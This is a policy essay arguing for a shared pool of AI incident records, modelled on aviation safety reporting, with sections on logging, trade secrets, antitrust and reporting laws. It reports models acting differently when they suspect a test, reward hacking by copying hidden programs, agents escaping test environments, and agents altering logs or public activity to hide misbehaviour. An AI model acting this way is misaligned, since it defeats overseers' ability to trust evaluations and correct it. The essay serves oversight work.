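An AI model can often tell a test from real work, and may behave better in the test. By contrast, recording a flight doesn't change how the aircraft itself performs. It might change how the crew behaves, but if the airline records every flight, the crew has no unrecorded flights on which to relax.

Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that awareness of testing had risen from 1–2% in an early-2025 Claude model to 20.6% in experimental models. In December 2026 the UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a steady rise.

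A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would, so the stronger evidence that suspicion distorts results comes from experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested. According to Hobbhahn, models showed more covert harmful behavior when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, argues that this undermines evaluations as evidence, and that more capable models will probably hide their awareness better.

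The effect on a rate could be large. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs but only 10% of customers' tasks, the cheating rate will be about 1.2% in evaluations and 4.6% for customers.

Suspicion could also push the rate up, because a model that believes nothing is real may do things in a test that it would refuse to do elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 recognized that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and carried on. But belief in a simulation doesn't explain every case. In four of Anthropic's runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, eventually recognized that the system it was attacking was real and still did not stop. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

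This is a good reason to pool records of ordinary use as well as test results. A model monitored on every task should be less likely to behave differently on any one of them. Comparing its rate of misbehavior in ordinary use with its rate in tests would also show how far the tests can be trusted, which developers can't learn from tests alone.

### How long a lesson lasts

Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, but AI developers release new models much more often. Gray Swan's list of new models includes five from OpenAI and Google dated between November 10 and 18, 2026. If AI records took three to six months to reach a pool, as PSA's records took to appear in ASIAS, many would describe models that customers had stopped using.

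Rates go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer that learned a rival's rate in the spring would know little about the model the rival was selling by winter.

Kinds of fault outlast individual models because developers train successive models in similar ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. OpenAI found that one agent, told to recreate a hidden program, had gained access to the original and copied it. The scoring system rewarded the copy, so training made such behavior more likely. Any developer that scores results automatically runs the same risk.

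In 2025 Hobbhahn described models searching for the files that would grade them. Eight months later OpenAI's agents were searching the internet for answers, and 21 of the 22 models in Kouremetis's study cheated when not warned against it. AISI's study that July found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat. The Decoder reported that the models' reasoning varied: GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but made exceptions for itself.

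A pool would therefore be more useful for learning about causes than for producing rankings. Agents running on models from two rival companies started probing their surroundings when given impossible tasks, and agents running on later models will probably do the same. Some remedies don't depend on the model, such as cutting off a test environment from the internet or checking that each task has a solution. Others, such as a change in training, would have to be measured again with every new version.

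### Logs for finding the cause

Investigators can find these causes only if someone kept the right records. Anthropic could trace an incident back to April because it still had transcripts of its old tests. The July incidents suggest several additions to the logs the SAFE draft would require.

Investigators need the agent's written reasoning, if the developer has it. Even with detailed transcripts, AISI could not be certain when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Investigators also need the settings of the test environment, since in Anthropic's case the prompt's description of internet access did not match what the network allowed.

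Logs have to be stored where the agent cannot edit them, because a log it can edit is poor evidence. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide cheating from the automatic grader, though none of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read. At AISI, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

Outside investigators need more than an extract chosen by the developer. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of its incidents and permission to question employees, for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI had METR and another research group, Redwood Research, assess its agents' behavior. Each arrangement covers only one developer's incidents, so neither can replace a shared pool. Full transcripts of customers' tasks would often contain private material, so a coded record like the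 one above would be easier to share.

Investigators of AI incidents have one advantage over the NTSB, which can't repeat a flight with the same crew and weather. If a developer keeps the exact version of the model, investigators can rerun the task many times, change one condition and see whether the misbehavior stops. OpenAI moved the models involved in its incident into restricted storage, which keeps such experiments possible.

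## Whether rival AI developers would share, and whether the law lets them

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airlines as a precedent for rivals helping one another on safety when he disclosed in Washington in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Sharing records of their own failures with competitors is harder than working together on safety, and developers may have good commercial and legal reasons not to share them.

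### Whether one developer's failure hurts the rest

An airline gains from preventing a rival's crash only if it would lose more from public fear after the crash than it would gain in passengers. For AI developers, much of the loss would probably come from regulation. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. Such a rule could also bind developers whose agents had never escaped.

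So far this threat has been weak in Washington. President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax", and in September Claims Journal gave any AI bill little chance of passing before the end of the year. The government can also act against a single company. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026. It did so because of the models' capabilities, not because of an accident, but restrictions on one developer give its rivals a chance to get ahead.

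AI customers can also switch developers. A software company can give two models the same task and see which one tampers with the tests, or look up Gray Swan's ranking, whereas airline passengers can't see the risk of a crash.

Because there are few AI developers, each stands to gain more when customers leave a rival after an incident. Suppose an incident costs one developer $90 million in business and leads to a rule that costs every other developer $10 million. If three rivals split the lost business equally, each gains $30 million and comes out $20 million ahead. With thirty rivals, each would gain only $3 million and end up $7 million worse off.

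Anthropic has built part of its identity on competing over safety. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the company's claim that this would push rivals to improve in a "race to the top". Airlines, by contrast, have a norm of not competing on safety. A developer that markets itself on safety has an obvious use for evidence that its competitors' models misbehave.

Competing on safety can also encourage disclosure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company has called more attention to its models' most worrying behavior, including a tendency to blackmail. But a company that publishes its failures for the sake of its reputation chooses which ones to publish and when, so its disclosures can't replace a shared pool of data with common definitions. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei concedes that learning to steer models has some commercial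 benefit but expects the race between companies to make it harder to work on safety. He believes only legislation can solve this problem.

The spillover condition therefore seems most likely to hold for dramatic events, such as an agent attacking a hospital, which could frighten the public and lead to new rules. It probably fails for everyday faults, such as a coding agent that keeps deleting tests, because customers may switch to another company's agent.

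A developer might still join an exchange that covered everyday faults, because it would learn how to fix its own. To keep members from using others' reports without contributing, the exchange could limit access to developers that report how many tasks they checked and let the organization holding the data test their monitors. Requiring a minimum number of reported faults would be a mistake, since it would penalize developers for fixing them.

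### What a record could give away

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A useful account of misbehavior must include its cause, which may lie in training. When OpenAI disclosed that its automatic scoring had rewarded an agent for copying a hidden program, it also told competitors something about how it scores its models. A full transcript might reveal much more, including the instructions and tools that make an agent work well. Even the number of tasks checked is sensitive, because it shows how much customers use a product.

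A short summary would often be enough. "The task had no legitimate solution, and the agent looked for the answer outside the test" is a useful warning that reveals neither the task nor the training method. But another company's engineers can't check a summary, just as airport managers couldn't question the pilots whose reports led to NASA's alerts. A neutral holder could help by reading the full record under contract and confirming that the summary is fair.

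Delaying the release of data should also work better for AI than for aviation, because an old rate of misbehavior is of little use to a rival's sales staff, while the lesson about its cause stays useful for longer. Urgent hazards need a separate route, as they have at NASA. A warning about test environments connected to the internet would have been useless to the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 if the holder had waited three months to pass it on.

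### Six companies are hard to disguise

Removing the name from a report protects an airline because dozens of others could have sent it. But only six companies take part in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. If a report describes an agent that controls a web browser and went on sale the week before, the other five may immediately know which company sent it.

Combined figures can leak too. In this invented example, three developers send a month's results to a pool, which publishes only the bottom row.

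| | Events | Tasks checked | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Developer B | 35 | 100,000 | 35 |
| Developer C | 15 | 100,000 | 15 |
| Pool | 60 | 300,000 | 20 |

A subtracts its own figures from the pool's totals and learns that the other two had 50 events in 200,000 tasks, but it can't tell which of them did worse. Then B withdraws, and the pool reissues the month's figures without it, showing 25 events in 200,000 tasks. Anyone who compares the two totals can see that B had 35 events. A can also subtract its own 10 events from the new total to find that C had 15.

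The carmakers' rule that each result must cover at least three companies would block the second total here. With a fourth member, however, both totals would meet the minimum and still expose B. The holder could round the figures, refuse to reissue old ones and combine several months in each release, but each step would make the data less useful. It could also admit more companies, as the SAFE exchange would, although a small developer's records would do little to disguise those of a company with a hundred times as many users.

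With only six members, it would be safer to assume that they will sometimes guess which company the information came from, and to limit what they may do with it. The Forum's agreement already restricts members to safety and security uses. De-identification is more useful in what the pool tells the public, because the public needs to know the cause of a problem and its remedy more than the company's name. The prospect of being named doesn't always deter companies from sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic named each other when they published their 2025 tests, though they had agreed to this beforehand.

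### Employees who report

A pilot who reports to NASA may avoid a suspended license. AI researchers don't need a government license, so the government has no comparable penalty to waive. They mainly risk their jobs, and they generally have no union to negotiate terms or supply a gatekeeper. Unlike a pilot who confesses to a mistake, a researcher who reports a model's misbehavior may be exposing a flaw in a product the company is about to sell, or a decision by their own manager.

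California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some of them, namely employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law. They are also protected if they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

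This law is designed to protect whistleblowers who believe their company is doing something dangerous or illegal. It does little for an engineer who wants to tell a neutral body that an agent edited its tests. The law's list of recipients doesn't include rival developers or outside evaluators.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were over safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

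The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly.

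The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. But two of the three dealt with outsiders about safety as part of their jobs, as members' staff would in a sharing program. Other researchers may reasonably decide to share less until they know what they're allowed to share. Delta's pilots left ASAP over extra check rides, a much milder consequence than dismissal.

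Developers could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what staff may send, to whom and after what review. ASAP also gives employees a representative on the committee that handles their reports. An AI company could let its safety staff elect a representative, even without a union.

### Whether companies should have a safe harbor

The draft SAFE exchange offers no safe harbor, and its backers don't think it needs one. In August, before anyone had to file a report, NVIDIA security executive Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Lawyers are likely to be more cautious. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations and advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

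The main reason to think that developers need some protection is that their failures are hard to detect. As with the FAA's disclosure program, a company has little financial reason to admit a violation that others are unlikely to find. Justin Philip Flores made a similar point in a comment on CircleID. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray even if nobody reports it, whereas the public learns of most AI failures only when the company chooses to disclose them. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed anything. A developer therefore loses little by staying silent, and the threat of a lawsuit after disclosure gives it another reason to do so.

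Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would grant AI providers immunity after a run of containment failures. There is also a principled objection to immunity. NASA's system protects an individual who made an honest mistake and could lose a career over it. A safe harbor for developers would protect large companies that chose to release the product, and might leave the people they harmed with no remedy.

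The objection is persuasive against waiving liability, but not against protecting the report itself. The law could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a report to the pool as evidence but let them use the original logs. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's network, the hospital could still sue the developer and demand those logs. The 2005 law on hospitals similarly protects reports but not patients' medical records. The FAA's disclosure program already protects companies as well as pilots.

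The same law could also protect the employee who wrote the report by forbidding the company to punish them. Its protection would have to exclude anything that another law requires companies to disclose, and it shouldn't excuse them from warning the victims.

Congress is considering increasing AI developers' liability. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft unconnected to the SAFE exchange, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Congress could increase liability and still protect safety reports, and the added liability would make that protection more valuable. Without the protection, greater liability would give developers another reason not to share safety information.

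### Antitrust and the proposed slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development of the most advanced systems. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

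The plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

Amodei had already written that the government didn't need to take part in talks between developers but would have to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. Lehane later said that OpenAI didn't believe it needed one to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety.

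The waiver drew little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

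Antitrust specialists were less hostile to cooperation, but most of them also opposed a formal exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most saw value in government guidance, and several suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

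Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Courts could reject the same defense of a joint slowdown, since it would limit what the companies offer their customers.

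### Why sharing fault data is different

The Chamber's question and the lawsuit are both about slowing down. Two developers that exchange reports of agents tampering with tests remain free to release any model, at any price, whenever they like. The exchange may increase competition by helping the weaker company improve its product. Courts generally weigh the benefits and harms of information exchanges. But Just Security warns that a coordinated limit on releases could resemble a restriction of output, which courts may condemn without considering its benefits and harms.

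Fault data can be commercially sensitive. Monthly task counts could show a rival how fast a product is growing, and a report on an unreleased model could reveal when it will go on sale. In 1996 the antitrust agencies said they would not normally challenge hospitals for exchanging price and cost data if an outside party managed the exchange, the data was more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five hospitals, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew that policy in 2023, but it is still a sensible model for a cautious lawyer. Six AI developers could easily meet the first three conditions, but they might exceed the 25% limit because the largest could well supply more than a quarter of the tasks.

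Uncertainty about the law can stop developers from sharing even when sharing would be legal. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones, according to ProMarket. An article in Just Security says company lawyers are unwilling to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers. The article's writers helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in the argument.

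Their best evidence is about *distillation*, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Chinese companies have used it to copy American models. American developers have a common interest in stopping it, and little to gain when it happens to a competitor. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6. But he also said the Forum's members had not even discussed how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. If those concerns can block cooperation when the companies' interests align so closely, they can probably block cooperation on everyday faults too.

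Companies can also use antitrust as an excuse not to share. The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic left out unreleased models. Comments by the International Center for Law & Economics cite an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may constrain such work, but a company also has commercial reasons to hide an unreleased model from its closest rival.

Just Security objects that a business review letter takes months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. The objection is much weaker for a permanent pool, whose members would submit their rules for review once and then share for years under the same terms. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also finds more room for joint safety work under existing law than the waiver debate suggests. A letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, but subscribers would find it hard to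 show that they lost anything because two companies compared faults.

### The bill in Congress

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to remove some of the doubt. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let companies exchange information about listed security risks without notifying anyone. They could also agree to delay or limit a model for the sole purpose of reducing those risks, but they would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing.

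In either case, a company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The part of the bill on sharing doesn't permit exchanges of price or cost information. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) includes a statement of support from Google.

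The bill's listed risks include theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor or shut it down, including through deception. An agent's escape from a test would probably qualify, but a coding agent deleting a failing test probably wouldn't, unless the developer could connect it to a loss of control. The bill wouldn't make it illegal to share reports of ordinary faults, but it has no clause confirming that sharing outside the list remains lawful, and a cautious lawyer might read the list as a limit. It also deals only with antitrust, so a victim could still use the reports in a lawsuit.

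Its prospects are uncertain. In September, Claims Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

### What developers must already report

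Some disclosure is now mandatory. The European Union's AI Act has imposed reporting duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
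| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| What counts | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers injuries or deaths after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after the developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. No one was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The deception category is the most likely to apply to that incident, but a lawyer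 could argue either way about whether it does.

These laws therefore leave most near misses to voluntary channels, much as aviation law does. They could also supply those channels with information, because from 2027 California's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, without identifying details. With only a handful of companies reporting, however, it too will struggle to disguise them.

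A broader reporting duty could do more harm. In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require AI developers to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain incidents. These include a model trying to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours.

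The bill would cover far more of the behavior that a pool needs to study, and it would make failing to report riskier. But a developer that monitors millions of tasks might find reportable attempts every day. Because the duty to report would begin when a company discovers an attempt, a company with a good monitor would have more to report than one that barely looked. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. A better rule might require immediate notice only when an agent has affected someone outside the company, and let developers share failed attempts through the pool.

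### Who could play NASA's part

Government offices that receive mandatory reports are poorly suited to receiving confidential ones. In California, the emergency office collects the reports, while the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, the law lets the office pass reports on to other agencies. New York's new office will be part of a financial regulator.

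The US Commerce Department has the technical staff because it contains NIST, the standards agency. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so it could play the role for AI developers that NASA plays for pilots. But according to Transformer, the three main federal bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would all create an AI regulator within Commerce that could block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4. If one did, developers couldn't trust NIST as pilots trust NASA unless NIST were legally independent of that regulator and banned from passing on names.

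There are also plans for an AI information sharing and analysis center, a body through which companies in an industry warn one another about attacks. According to ProMarket, the center is meant for exchanging information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it might duplicate the Forum's work and fail to cover everyday misbehavior.

Accascina, who criticized SAFE's lack of a public recipient, also proposes that the OECD and United Nations agencies ask for access to SAFE's combined findings and, in return, help spread its lessons to countries without large AI companies. These organizations would have no veto and would not see confidential reports, so someone else would still have to receive the reports, question the people who wrote them and keep their names secret.
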